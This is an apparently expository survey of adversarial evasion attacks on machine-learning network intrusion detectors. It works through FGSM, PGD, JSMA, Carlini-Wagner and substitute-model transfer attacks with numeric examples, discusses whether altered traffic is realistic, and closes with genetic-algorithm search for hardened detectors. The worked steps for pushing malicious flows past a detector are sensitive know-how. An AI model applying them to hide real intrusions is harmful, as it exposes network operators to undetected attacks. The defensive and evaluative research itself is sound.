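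A logistic detector, which has no hidden layers, has weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$, bias $-0.5$ and an alert threshold of 0.5. A malicious flow has the features $(0.6, 0.2, 0.4)$. Its logit is $1.2 - 0.2 + 0.2 - 0.5 = 0.7$ and its score is 0.67, so the detector raises an alert. The gradient of the loss with respect to the features is $-0.33$ times the weights, so its signs are $(-, +, -)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the altered flow is $(0.35, 0.45, 0.15)$. Its logit is $0.7 - 0.45 + 0.075 - 0.5 = -0.175$ and its score is 0.46, so the detector classifies it as benign.

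The attack lowers a linear detector's logit by $\varepsilon\sum_j |w_j|$, here $0.25 \times 3.5 = 0.875$. Small changes can be enough because their effects add up across features. In a detector with 80 features and weights of size 0.5, the sum is 40, so a change of only 0.02 per feature lowers the logit by 0.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move it by about 0.09. Zaro's convolutional network showed the same contrast between gradient attacks and random changes of equal size.

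FGSM can also fail because of rounding. When the logit exceeds about 17, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds the score $f_\theta(x)$ to exactly 1. The factor $f_\theta(x)-1$ is then zero, so the computed gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the flow unchanged. A very confident detector can therefore appear robust to attacks that use the gradient of the loss.

### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

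In a network with hidden layers, the gradient at the starting point may be wrong a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made a standard test in 2017, recomputes it after every small step of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),1)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ puts any feature that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back at the limit.

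Suppose the logistic detector gains one hidden unit that adds $4\max(0, x_2 - 0.4)$ to the logit. The unit is inactive for the original flow, so FGSM computes the same gradient and reaches the same point, $(0.35, 0.45, 0.15)$. There the unit adds 0.2, which raises the logit to 0.025 and the score to 0.506, so the detector still raises an alert.

PGD with steps of 0.0625 reaches that point after four steps. The fifth gradient includes the active unit, so the fifth step lowers the second feature to 0.3875. The step would also lower the first and third features, but the projection holds them at 0.35 and 0.15. The logit is now $-0.1125$ and the score 0.47, so the flow passes.

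PGD needs one gradient per step. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) used 40 steps of $\varepsilon/4$, while *AMDS* (2026), a study of a multi-stage defence, used 20 steps. The standard form starts from a random point within the limit. Without the random start, the method is usually called the basic iterative method (BIM), although Raj and colleagues call their version PGD.

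### The smallest change that works: JSMA and Carlini-Wagner

FGSM and PGD maximise the detector's loss within a fixed limit on the size of the change to the input. Two other attacks look for a small change that makes the detector misclassify the input.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published in 2016, tries to change as few features as possible. It computes the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with each input feature:

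$$J_{kj}(x) = \frac{\partial F_k(x)}{\partial x_j},$$

where $F_k$ is the score for class $k$. From this table the attacker ranks the features by how strongly they push the flow towards the desired class and away from the others. With only two classes, and a free choice between raising and lowering a feature, the ranking reduces to the size of $\partial f_\theta/\partial x_j$. The attacker changes the top feature by a fixed amount, recomputes the table, and repeats until the class flips or the allowance runs out.

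For the logistic detector the derivatives are $(0.44, -0.22, 0.11)$, so JSMA picks the first feature. Lowering it in steps of 0.1 takes the logit from 0.7 to 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and $-0.1$, so the flow passes after four steps with only one feature changed. Each step needs a new Jacobian, which takes one backward pass per class, so JSMA is slower against detectors with many attack classes.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack (C&W), from 2017, handles both aims in one formula. In its common Euclidean version, the attacker solves

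$$\min_\delta\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\,g(x+\delta),\qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

$Z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, and $t$ is the class the attacker wants. The function $g$ stays positive until $t$ has the highest logit. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far ahead $t$ should be, and $c$ sets how much weight the attack gives to success relative to keeping the change small. Because $g$ uses logits instead of the score, it avoids the rounding problem that can stop FGSM.

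The constant $c$ is hard to guess, so the attacker searches for it. In the logistic example, with $\kappa=0$ and benign as the target class, $g$ is the positive part of the logit. The best change lowers the logit to 0.44 at $c = 0.1$ and to 0.18 at $c = 0.2$. From $c \approx 0.27$ upwards, the flow reaches the boundary. Each value of $c$ requires a separate optimisation over many gradient steps, so C&W needs much more computation than FGSM. The *AMDS* experiments used 20 rounds of this search and ran C&W on only 500 samples.

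The three ways of measuring the change lead to different altered flows, even for this small detector. The table gives the smallest change that brings the original flow to a score of exactly 0.5.

| What the attacker minimises | Flow at the boundary | Largest change | Straight-line distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change, as in FGSM and PGD | (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 3 |
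| Straight-line distance, as in C&W | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.27 | 0.31 | 3 |
| Number of features, as in JSMA | (0.25, 0.20, 0.40) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 |

### Early tests on NSL-KDD and Kitsune

Wang (2018), in *Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection With Adversaries*, tested attack algorithms from image recognition on a neural detector trained on NSL-KDD and found that it was vulnerable. Wang also examined which features the attacks relied on. This matters more for traffic than for images because an attacker can control only some features of a flow.

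In *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019) attacked Kitsune, a detector that trains autoencoders only on benign traffic and raises an alert when the reconstruction error is too high. They changed its normalised features directly and added a fourth attack, the elastic net method, which extends C&W with a penalty on the total change.

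| Attack | Success in "integrity" runs | Features changed | Total change | Success in "availability" runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 100 | 108 | 4% |
| JSMA | 100% | 2.33 | 10.73 | 0% |
| C&W | 100% | 100 | 7.44 | 100% |
| Elastic net | 100% | 1.21 | 4.94 | 100% |

The changes were large. Kitsune scales each feature so that its range in training runs from 0 to 1. FGSM changed the 100 features by a total of 108, or about 1.08 each, which is more than the entire range seen in training. The elastic net attack needed to change only one or two features, but it moved them by several times that range.

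It is also unclear which column measures evasion. Clements and colleagues define an integrity attack as one that hides malicious traffic, yet they write that they ran these attacks on 1,000 benign samples. If so, the 100% figures show how easily benign traffic can be made to raise alarms, and the harder "availability" runs are closer to evasion. They explain that those runs were harder because the threshold lies much closer to the benign data, which fits this reading. C&W and the elastic net attack succeeded every time in both sets of runs, so Kitsune is vulnerable to them whichever column measures evasion, but the success of FGSM and JSMA at evasion depends on which column is the right one.

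### How much malicious traffic still raises an alert

*Untargeted White-box Adversarial Attack with Heuristic Defence Methods* (Roshan, Zafar and Haque, 2023) gives the full counts of hits and misses, so its results are unusually easy to interpret. The detector was a feed-forward network with four hidden layers (60, 40, 20 and 10 neurons), trained on part of CIC-IDS2017. The test set contained 43,193 benign and 47,667 malicious flows. FGSM and PGD could change each feature by up to 0.003 after rescaling.

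| Attack | Recall on malicious flows | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.74% | 2.8% | 98.54% |
| FGSM | 25.83% | 7.4% | 57.59% |
| JSMA | 38.51% | 2.4% | 66.58% |
| PGD | 24.55% | 7.6% | 56.81% |
| C&W | 29.56% | 2.7% | 61.74% |

Between 61% and 75% of the malicious flows passed as benign. Accuracy fell by only 32 to 42 percentage points, because nearly half of the test set was benign. FGSM and PGD also raised the false-positive rate, because Roshan and colleagues attacked the benign flows as well, which an intruder who wants to stay hidden would have no reason to do.

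Two settings probably weakened the stronger attacks, PGD and C&W. The published step size for PGD is 10, more than 3,000 times the 0.003 limit on the change. With such a large step, the projection moves every feature to the edge of its allowed range each time, and PGD loses the small corrections that distinguish it from FGSM. That would explain why the two attacks' results differed by about one percentage point. C&W has no fixed limit on the change, so if a flow still raised an alert, the search probably stopped too early. Roshan and colleagues ran it for ten rounds of at most ten steps each.

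The limit of 0.003 looks far smaller than the roughly fivefold changes that did similar damage in Zaro's tests, but much of this difference may come from scaling. Zaro took logarithms first, so a fixed step multiplies the original feature by a fixed factor. Roshan and colleagues describe min-max scaling in their attack procedure but standardisation elsewhere. With min-max scaling, if a byte count ranges up to 10 million, a limit of 0.003 allows a change of 30,000 bytes, far more than many whole flows contain. The same $\varepsilon$ can therefore allow much larger changes in one study than in another.

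### Studies that report only overall scores

Most of the newer papers classify flows into many types or give only averages, and neither answers the question of how many attacks go unnoticed. Some of them have a column labelled recall or detection rate that looks like an answer. It is an average over all classes, weighted by class size. If class $c$ has $n_c$ of the $N$ test flows and the detector gets $TP_c$ of them right, this average is

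$$\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{TP_c}{n_c} = \frac{\sum_c TP_c}{N},$$

which is just the accuracy. The two columns always agree, and benign flows count towards both.

*Adversarial Attack and Defense in AI-Powered Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) reports attacks on APELID using the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset. APELID combines the weighted votes of four tree-based models and one neural network. The abstract says FGSM reduced APELID's accuracy from 99.7% to 1.14%, but the detailed results show that 1.14% is the accuracy of the neural network alone, which scored 97.54% on clean data. The full ensemble stayed at 99.70% because the neural network has only a tenth of the vote.

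The neural network's accuracy was 19.78% under JSMA, 43.47% under PGD and 22.74% under C&W. Strangely, PGD did less damage than FGSM, although repeated steps within the same limit should do at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues don't state the limits, so the attacks may have had different strengths. The detector also chose among 12 classes, so mistaking one denial-of-service attack for another counted as an error even though an analyst would still have received an alert. The 1.14% accuracy under FGSM therefore doesn't show what share of attacks the detector missed.

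Raj and colleagues also sorted traffic into 12 classes, using ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.2 million flows from a network of connected devices. They compared a feed-forward network (which they call a CNN, although it has no convolutional layers), a long short-term memory (LSTM) recurrent network, and a random forest. The features were standardised, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is a hundredth of a standard deviation. Each cell gives accuracy under FGSM, then under PGD.

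| $\varepsilon$ | Feed-forward network | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| 0.01 | 95.5% / 85.4% | 85.0% / 68.6% | 26.8% / 26.9% |
| 0.05 | 56.1% / 45.3% | 58.3% / 49.0% | 26.6% / 26.6% |
| 0.1 | 49.5% / 28.7% | 51.3% / 29.6% | 26.6% / 28.0% |

PGD reduced both neural networks' accuracy more than FGSM did at every attack strength, as the theory predicts. Raj and colleagues found that FGSM reduced accuracy most on benign traffic, so much of the lost accuracy comes from false alarms.

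Accuracy can be a misleading measure of robustness. In *SHIELD-IDS* (Zaman and Shahzad, 2026), FGSM at a strength of 0.1 lowered the accuracy of an undefended neural network on CIC-IDS2017 from 98.5% to 72.0%, while a support vector machine kept an accuracy of 86.5% on the same attacked data. However, the support vector machine's average precision was 74.82%, which is 0.865 squared after rounding. A model gets that combination when it gives every flow the same label and that label is right 86.5% of the time. If that label was benign, the larger class in the dataset as a whole, the support vector machine detected no attacks.

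*A Multi-Model Hybrid Defense Approach Against White-box Adversarial Attacks* (Roshan, 2026) also reports the damage as accuracy, which was 26.5% under FGSM and 49.6% under C&W. These results confirm that gradient attacks can badly degrade an undefended detector, but they don't measure how many attacks it would miss at a false-alarm rate an analyst could tolerate.

### Depth, features and the meaning of a small change

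The largest of these experiments is in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), which tested about 2,200 configurations on the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with FGSM, PGD and BIM. It measured an attack's success rate as how often it turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. The rate was lowest for networks with one hidden layer and rose steadily up to five layers. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made little difference.

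More features generally helped the attacker, as the sum $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$ suggests, because changing each extra feature shifts the detector's output a little further. But at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $0.3$, attacks succeeded more often on networks with 12 features than on those with 30. elShehaby and Matrawy think this is because each of the 12 features has so much influence that any change to it matters.

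Networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, were much harder to attack than networks with smoother functions. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute this to gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless to the attacker although the model may still be easy to fool. ReLU's gradient is zero for negative inputs, so the attacker loses some of the gradient information. If they are right, the low success rates are partly due to weak attacks, and a method that doesn't need these gradients might do better.

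An attack's success also depends on how the size of the change is measured. In the *AMDS* experiments on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, PGD succeeded on only 16.6% of samples when the Euclidean distance between the original and altered inputs was limited to 0.02. This low rate does not necessarily mean the detector was robust, because the limit allowed much smaller changes than a limit of 0.02 on the largest single change. The latter lets an attacker move all 77 features by 0.02 each, while the Euclidean limit allows only $0.02/\sqrt{77} \approx 0.0023$ each if the change is spread evenly.

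### Attacks built on a substitute model

All the neural-network results above assume that the attacker can read the weights. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), a systematic review, 60% of the studies it covered dealt with such white-box attacks. Keeping the weights secret removes the attacker's direct access to the gradient, but often not the attack. The attacker can compute the change from the gradient of a substitute $\hat f$ trained on similar traffic:

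$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\hat f(x),1)\big).$$

An attack transfers if the real detector also classifies $x'$ as benign. This can happen because models trained on similar data tend to learn similar relationships between features and classes.

The reason is clearest with FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient. Suppose the attacker doesn't know the logistic detector's weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and trains a substitute whose weights are $(1.2, -0.4, 0.9)$. All three values are wrong, but their signs are right, so the substitute produces exactly the same altered flow as the real weights. If the third sign were also wrong, the altered flow would be $(0.35, 0.45, 0.65)$. Its logit in the real detector is 0.075, so it just fails to pass. With that sign still wrong, the flow would pass if the attacker raised $\varepsilon$ from 0.25 to slightly more than 0.28.

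The attacker still needs to know roughly which features the detector uses and how it scales them. Keeping the feature set secret would therefore hinder an attacker more than keeping the weights secret, at least if the attacker can collect similar traffic.

Raj and colleagues tested transfer between very different models. A random forest has no gradient to follow, so they built the altered flows on their feed-forward network and gave them to the forest. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8%, while the network's was still 95.5%. This is unusual, because a transferred attack normally does less damage to the second model than to the first.

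The forest was probably fragile to almost any small shift in its inputs. Raj and colleagues included each flow's identifier and timestamp among the features. Attacks in a test network run at set times, so a forest could learn to recognise them by narrow time windows, and a shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation might move a flow out of its window. This would also explain the near-perfect clean accuracy. Benign flows make up 26.9% of the test set, and a model that classified everything as benign would have an average F1 score of 0.114. The attacked forest scored 0.116, so it seems to have classified almost every flow as benign, although the paper's breakdown by category describes benign traffic as the part that failed. The published scores don't include a test of the forest with random changes of the same size, which would show whether the gradient contributed anything.

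The APELID experiment doesn't show whether the attack transfers. FGSM flows built on the neural network left the ensemble's accuracy at 99.70%, the same as on clean flows. That would be evidence against transfer if all five models had received the same flows, as they would from a real sensor. But in the published procedure, each model receives its own set of altered flows, so the tree models may never have been tested on the ones that fooled the neural network.

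Researchers disagree about how much gradient attacks matter outside the laboratory. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, consider that an outsider can at most use a white-box method to attack their own model and then transfer the attack to the detector. elShehaby and Matrawy are more sceptical, and cite an earlier paper that found no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection.

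A change that transfers between models must also still work once it is saved as packets. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used a version of FGSM that alters only packet timing, and computed the changes on a substitute autoencoder. While still in memory, the altered data clearly shifted the reconstruction error. When the researchers saved it as packets and read it back, rounding the times to whole microseconds and forcing timestamps to move forward returned the malicious traffic almost to its original score.

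## Which altered feature values real traffic can produce

Most published attacks skip the step where Bunzel and Siwakoti's attack failed, which is converting altered feature values into packets. elShehaby and Matrawy (2023) point out in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that most of this research edits the feature vector itself, which an outsider normally cannot do. Many of the resulting vectors could not come from real traffic.

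A flow exporter computes all of a flow's features from the same packets, so the features must be consistent. If a flow has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, its mean packet length is 500 bytes and its largest packet is at least that long. FGSM changes each feature separately. It might raise the byte total to 5,500, lower the mean to 450 and leave the packet count at 10, but ten packets with a mean of 450 bytes add up to only 4,500.

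Other features can change little or not at all. A flag that already equals 1 cannot go higher, and the protocol field holds a code number, so adding a fraction to it is meaningless. The target determines the "backward" features, such as how many packets it sends back and how quickly. In their 2021 analysis of realistic attacks, Apruzzese and colleagues also note that a TCP packet cannot exceed 64 kilobytes and that some exporters cap the duration of a flow.

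A vector can also describe possible traffic that no longer does harm. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, illustrate this with Slowloris, an attack that exhausts a web server by holding many connections open. In their example, packets arrive 20 to 30 seconds apart, and the server closes any connection that stays silent for more than 30 seconds. They consider three altered versions of the flow, all of which might fool a detector.

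| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Result on a real network |
|---|---|---|
| 22 s | 28 s | The attack works |
| 18 s | 32 s | The server closes the connection, so the attack fails |
| 26 s | 24 s | Impossible, because the shortest gap exceeds the longest |

An experiment that only fed these vectors to the detector would count three successful evasions.

### Four conditions for a real attack

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) defines these obstacles in general terms. The paper studies Android malware, but its definitions also fit network traffic. Let $z$ be the traffic and $\varphi$ the feature extraction, so the detector receives $x = \varphi(z)$. A real attacker applies a transformation $T$ to the traffic, and the detector receives $\varphi(T(z))$. The altered traffic $T(z)$ has to meet four conditions.

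*Available transformations* are the changes the attacker can make. Someone running Slowloris can delay packets or send extra ones, but cannot directly set the number or timing of the server's replies.

*Preserved semantics* means that the altered traffic still does its job. Pierazzi and colleagues define this through a set of tests that must give the same result for the original and the altered object. For Slowloris, the obvious test is whether the server still holds the connection open, and the version with a 32-second gap fails it.

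*Plausibility* means that the traffic looks genuine to a person who inspects it, which is hard to check automatically. *PLAA* (2026), a study of packet-level attacks, scores how closely the altered traffic matches the original attack in length, timing and sending rate. A good score shows that the attack has changed little, but the traffic may still look abnormal to an analyst.

*Robustness to preprocessing* means that the change survives every step between the attacker and the model. One such step is export, which may split a long Slowloris connection into several records with different features. Another is rounding timestamps, as in Bunzel and Siwakoti's experiment.

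Meeting these conditions usually alters features that the attacker did not intend to change. If $\delta^*$ is the change that the gradient recommends, the detector receives

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ contains the side effects. Delaying packets to increase the average gap, for example, also lengthens the flow and lowers its packet rate. The side effects do not follow the gradient, so they can help the attacker or hurt.

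Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack with real objects can exist only if some permitted change to the feature vector fools the model. Such a change does not guarantee an attack, because there may be no real object with the required features. It does guarantee one if the attacker can produce an object for every permitted vector, as with images, where each pixel can change independently.

### The logistic detector with one fixed feature

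The logistic detector with weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and bias $-0.5$ shows how much a single fixed feature can cost the attacker. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ got the malicious flow $(0.6, 0.2, 0.4)$ past it. Suppose now that the first feature is the number of packets the server sends back, and that the attacker cannot lower it. The same step on the other two features gives $(0.6, 0.45, 0.15)$. The logit is

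$$1.2 - 0.45 + 0.075 - 0.5 = 0.325,$$

and the score is 0.58, so the detector still raises an alert.

If $C$ is the set of features that the attacker can change freely, the largest possible drop in the logit is $\varepsilon\sum_{j\in C}|w_j|$. Here, fixing the feature with the largest weight reduces this maximum from 0.875 to 0.375. The attacker can compensate with a larger step. If no feature can go below zero, the flow passes once $\varepsilon$ is slightly above 0.5, compared with 0.2 when all three features were free.

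Side effects can work against the attacker. Suppose the second feature is the number of packets the attacker sends, and each increase of 0.1 in it prompts enough replies to raise the first feature by 0.02. The step then produces $(0.65, 0.45, 0.15)$, with a logit of 0.425 and a score of 0.60. If the replies raised the first feature by more than half the increase in the second, sending extra packets would make the flow easier to detect, even though the gradient would still point towards sending more.

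### Attack success under constraints

In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) found that such constraints did not protect detectors, contrary to their expectation. They trained feed-forward networks on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 and adapted JSMA to respect the transport protocol. If the attack switched a flow to a service that runs only over TCP, it also changed the protocol to TCP and set to zero all features that TCP flows don't have. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. In one NSL-KDD run, it changed about four features on average.

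The detector in that run classified 2,532 of the 6,416 malicious flows as benign before any attack, and the success rate covers only the remaining 3,884. The constraints were also loose enough to let the attack change the service to IRC, a chat protocol, which it often did because IRC flows in the dataset are mostly benign. But malicious traffic aimed at a web server would no longer reach that server if it became IRC traffic.

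The researchers acknowledged that they could not replay the old attacks to see whether they still worked, so they locked random sets of features and attacked the 317 flows most typical of their classes. Success began to fall noticeably when the attacker was down to about 12 of the 41 features, and was just under 50% with five. This suggests that even a few free features can be enough for an attack to succeed, although the features a real attacker controls are not a random selection.

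A year later, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their algorithm started with every possible rule of a certain form and deleted each rule that any real record broke. For NSL-KDD, reduced to 11 features, 5,330 rules remained. One is that a connection rejected at the start carries zero bytes.

They then attacked the model with PGD, moving the continuous features by 0.01 at each step. After more than ten steps, between 60% and 82% of the altered records broke the rules. An attack that changed only the most influential feature at each step broke the rules in at most 10% of its records after ten steps.

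The most quoted benefit of the constraints, a 34% recovery in model accuracy, comes from a second dataset, of phishing websites. On the network data, accuracy also rose when PGD ran for many steps, because a growing number of records could not be repaired to fit the rules, and the researchers counted these as correctly classified. As with APELID, any wrong class counts as an error in these accuracy figures.

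The learned rules seem fairly sound, since only 1.7% of the real test records broke any of them when they were learned from the training set alone. However, some rules probably reflect peculiarities of the test network, such as one about a pattern of failed connections that came almost entirely from scanning attacks. Some of the rejected records might therefore represent traffic that could occur but that the dataset did not contain.

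The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. PGD changes every feature and breaks many rules, while attacks that change a few features mostly comply. However, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) notes that realism does not depend on how many features an attack changes. For example, the elastic net attack on Kitsune is unrealistic because its changes, though few, are very large.

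### The dispute over realism

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for gradient attacks outside research. They found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and misuse. A security company also gave them data from its working phishing detector, which in July 2022 was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples that needed expert review. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data, and the few others they examined used tricks known for decades. The researchers also studied a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors, where the teams in first and third place relied only on their own expertise.

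This evidence would miss strong gradient attacks, because the 9,000 samples lay close to the detector's decision boundary and such an attack would push a page well past it, where no expert would review the page. The case studies also concern phishing and spam, not network intrusion. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty in their slides, where they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

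elShehaby and Matrawy, who make the case specifically for intrusion detectors, see three routes that might work in practice: random changes to the traffic, indirect feedback about the detector's decisions, and a substitute model trained on current data like the target's. Their experiments also indicate that regularly retraining a detector on new traffic can weaken gradient attacks even if the new data contain no attacked examples.

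Other attacks have succeeded under tighter limits. *Subverting Network Intrusion Detection* penalised changes to hard-to-manipulate features more heavily, and its attacks still worked on two benchmark datasets. Debicha reports fooling detectors with altered botnet traffic, without access to the model and under as many constraints as possible. Some attacks need no feedback from the target, but according to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), two recent examples depend on training data that resemble the victim's network.

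An attacker may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random variations and keep the best one at each step. An outside attacker cannot see a network detector's scores and would need a substitute model to rank the variations. Attackers could also reuse one change for many flows, so only one person would have to compute it. Sheatsley and McDaniel's group found that a single fixed change to three features sometimes made the model misclassify more than 80% of the test set.

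The sceptics are right that unconstrained success rates overstate what an attacker could achieve with changes of the same size. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, describe their unconstrained results as a weakness of the model, not as proof that the traffic could exist. But the absence of known gradient attacks does not show that a detector would withstand one. The evidence that could settle the matter is mostly missing. elShehaby and Matrawy find that even attacks on real packets lack tests of whether the altered traffic still does harm.

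### What this means for defences

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the detector also learns from inputs altered by an attack. If unconstrained PGD generates those inputs, most of them may be flows that real traffic cannot produce. The detector then learns to resist inputs it will never receive, and a good score against more PGD inputs does not show how it would handle an altered flow that an attacker could send.

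A detector that resists every change up to $\varepsilon$ also resists the changes real traffic can produce within that limit, but training against PGD shows only that PGD fails, and another method might still find a change that works. Real attackers are also not bound by $\varepsilon$. An attacker who can add a hundred harmless packets to a flow may move its packet count much further than any small $\varepsilon$ allows. Pierazzi and colleagues consider a cap on the size of the change less relevant for attacks on real objects. In the logistic example with the fixed feature, a test at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ would find no evasion, although the attacker succeeds just above 0.5.

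A more realistic test would alter recorded packets, check that the attack still works, and run the exporter again so that the features stay consistent with one another. Defenders can also consider the attacker's constraints when choosing features. elShehaby and Matrawy describe a method that scores how easily an attacker could change each feature and keeps only those that are hard to change.

However, removing features can reduce detection. When elShehaby and Matrawy cut their networks' inputs from 30 features to the 12 most informative ones, recall fell from above 99.9% to about 95%. Selecting features by how hard they are to change could lower recall further, because the features an attacker cannot control are not necessarily the ones that best reveal an attack.

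## How a genetic algorithm searches for a hardened detector

A defender choosing which of a detector's 30 features to keep has more than a billion possible subsets, far too many to train a network on each, and no gradient to follow from one subset to a better one. The same difficulty arises when the defender chooses how many layers a network has, which neurons to remove, or which attacked flows to add to the training data. A genetic algorithm (GA) searches among such options by scoring a set of candidates and building new ones from the best.

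Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, write the general procedure as a loop. Let $P_t$ be the population of candidates in generation $t$, and $F$ the fitness function that scores them. Each generation computes

$$M_t = S(P_t; F), \qquad Q_t = V(M_t), \qquad P_{t+1} = E(P_t \cup Q_t; F).$$

The operator $S$ selects parents with high fitness. $V$ produces offspring from them by recombination, which joins parts of two parents, and mutation, which changes a part at random. $E$ forms the next population from the old candidates and the offspring. The loop ends after a set number of generations or when the best score stops rising.

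### One generation, worked through

Suppose a defender wants to choose three settings for a neural detector: the number of hidden layers, the number of neurons in each, and the share of training flows that FGSM has altered. A candidate is then a short list such as (3, 64, 20%). This way of writing a candidate down is called its encoding. The defender draws four lists at random, trains a detector from each, and measures its accuracy on validation flows before and after an FGSM attack. The fitness gives both measurements equal weight:

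$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{clean}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{FGSM}}.$$

All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Settings | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 64, 5%) | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| B | (3, 64, 20%) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 |
| C | (1, 128, 50%) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.825 |
| D | (5, 256, 0%) | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

B and C have the highest fitness, so they become the parents. Recombination cuts both lists at the same place, here after the first entry, and swaps the ends. That produces (3, 128, 50%) and (1, 64, 20%). Mutation then happens to change the second child's 20% to 40%, a value that none of the four original candidates had. Without mutation, the search could only rearrange the values present in the first population.

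The defender trains and attacks the two children. Suppose they reach (0.92, 0.78) and (0.96, 0.50), for fitness scores of 0.85 and 0.73. If the best four of the six candidates form the next population, A and D drop out and the average fitness rises from about 0.68 to 0.80.

Each candidate needs its own FGSM attack because the altered flows depend on that candidate's gradients. If the defender computed the altered flows once and reused them for every candidate, the score would measure how well one attack transfers to other networks.

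Including accuracy in the fitness score is also risky, because a detector that labels every flow benign can score well. In CIC-IDS2017, where 20% of flows are malicious, such a detector would have a fitness of 0.80 with or without an attack and would replace B as a parent. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate avoids this problem.

The winner's score also tends to overstate its performance. Training starts from random weights, so two detectors with identical settings get slightly different scores. If 1,000 equally good candidates had scores that varied with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best one would on average look about 0.03 better than it really is. The defender therefore has to test the final choice on flows not used in the search.

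### What a candidate can be

Dong and colleagues sort evolutionary defences by what the search changes: the training data, the model's design, how the model is trained, or the safeguards around it at deployment. For an intrusion detector, the search could change the training settings, as in the example, or a list of layer sizes.

When the candidates are training examples, the search often works like an attack. Each candidate is an altered malicious flow, and its fitness is high if the current detector calls it benign. The defender then adds the most successful flows to the training data with the label "malicious". Attackers can run the same search. The systematic review *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* describes an experiment in which Alhajjar and colleagues used a GA to alter traffic records and fool 11 kinds of classifier. On average, the altered records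 evaded detection 99.95% of the time on NSL-KDD and 100% on UNSW-NB15. Random changes succeeded at least 96% of the time, so the evolutionary search had very little room to improve on them. A defender who trains on evolved examples therefore needs to compare the resulting detector with one trained on randomly altered examples.

A candidate can also be a repair to a detector that may contain a backdoor. For example, it could be a list with one bit per neuron, where 1 keeps the neuron and 0 removes it. The backdoored detector of Bachl and colleagues, which has five layers of 512 neurons, would need 2,560 bits. Such a repair is harder to score than a defence against FGSM, because the defender can run FGSM on any candidate but needs the trigger, or a good guess at it, to measure a backdoor's success rate.

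Gradient descent can't make these choices directly. The number of layers must be a whole number, so the loss has no derivative with respect to it. Gradient descent can't optimise accuracy directly either, because accuracy changes only when a flow's score crosses the alert threshold, so its gradient with respect to the weights is usually zero. A GA needs only the value of the fitness function, so it works equally well if the detector is a random forest, which has no gradient.

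For the weights themselves, gradient descent is far more efficient. One backward pass gives a separate slope for every weight, perhaps hundreds of thousands of them, while a fitness score is a single number for the whole candidate. The two methods can therefore divide the work:

$$\max_z\ F\big(z, \theta^*(z)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(z) = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; z).$$

The GA searches over the discrete choices $z$, and ordinary training finds the weights $\theta^*(z)$ for each $z$. Dong and colleagues use the term memetic computing for methods that combine a population search with local improvement of its members. They consider it promising for AI safety because it uses gradients where they exist while keeping a varied population.

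### One score or several

The equal weights in the example determined which candidates became parents. If clean accuracy has weight $w$ and accuracy under FGSM has weight $1-w$, each of the four original candidates is best for some value of $w$.

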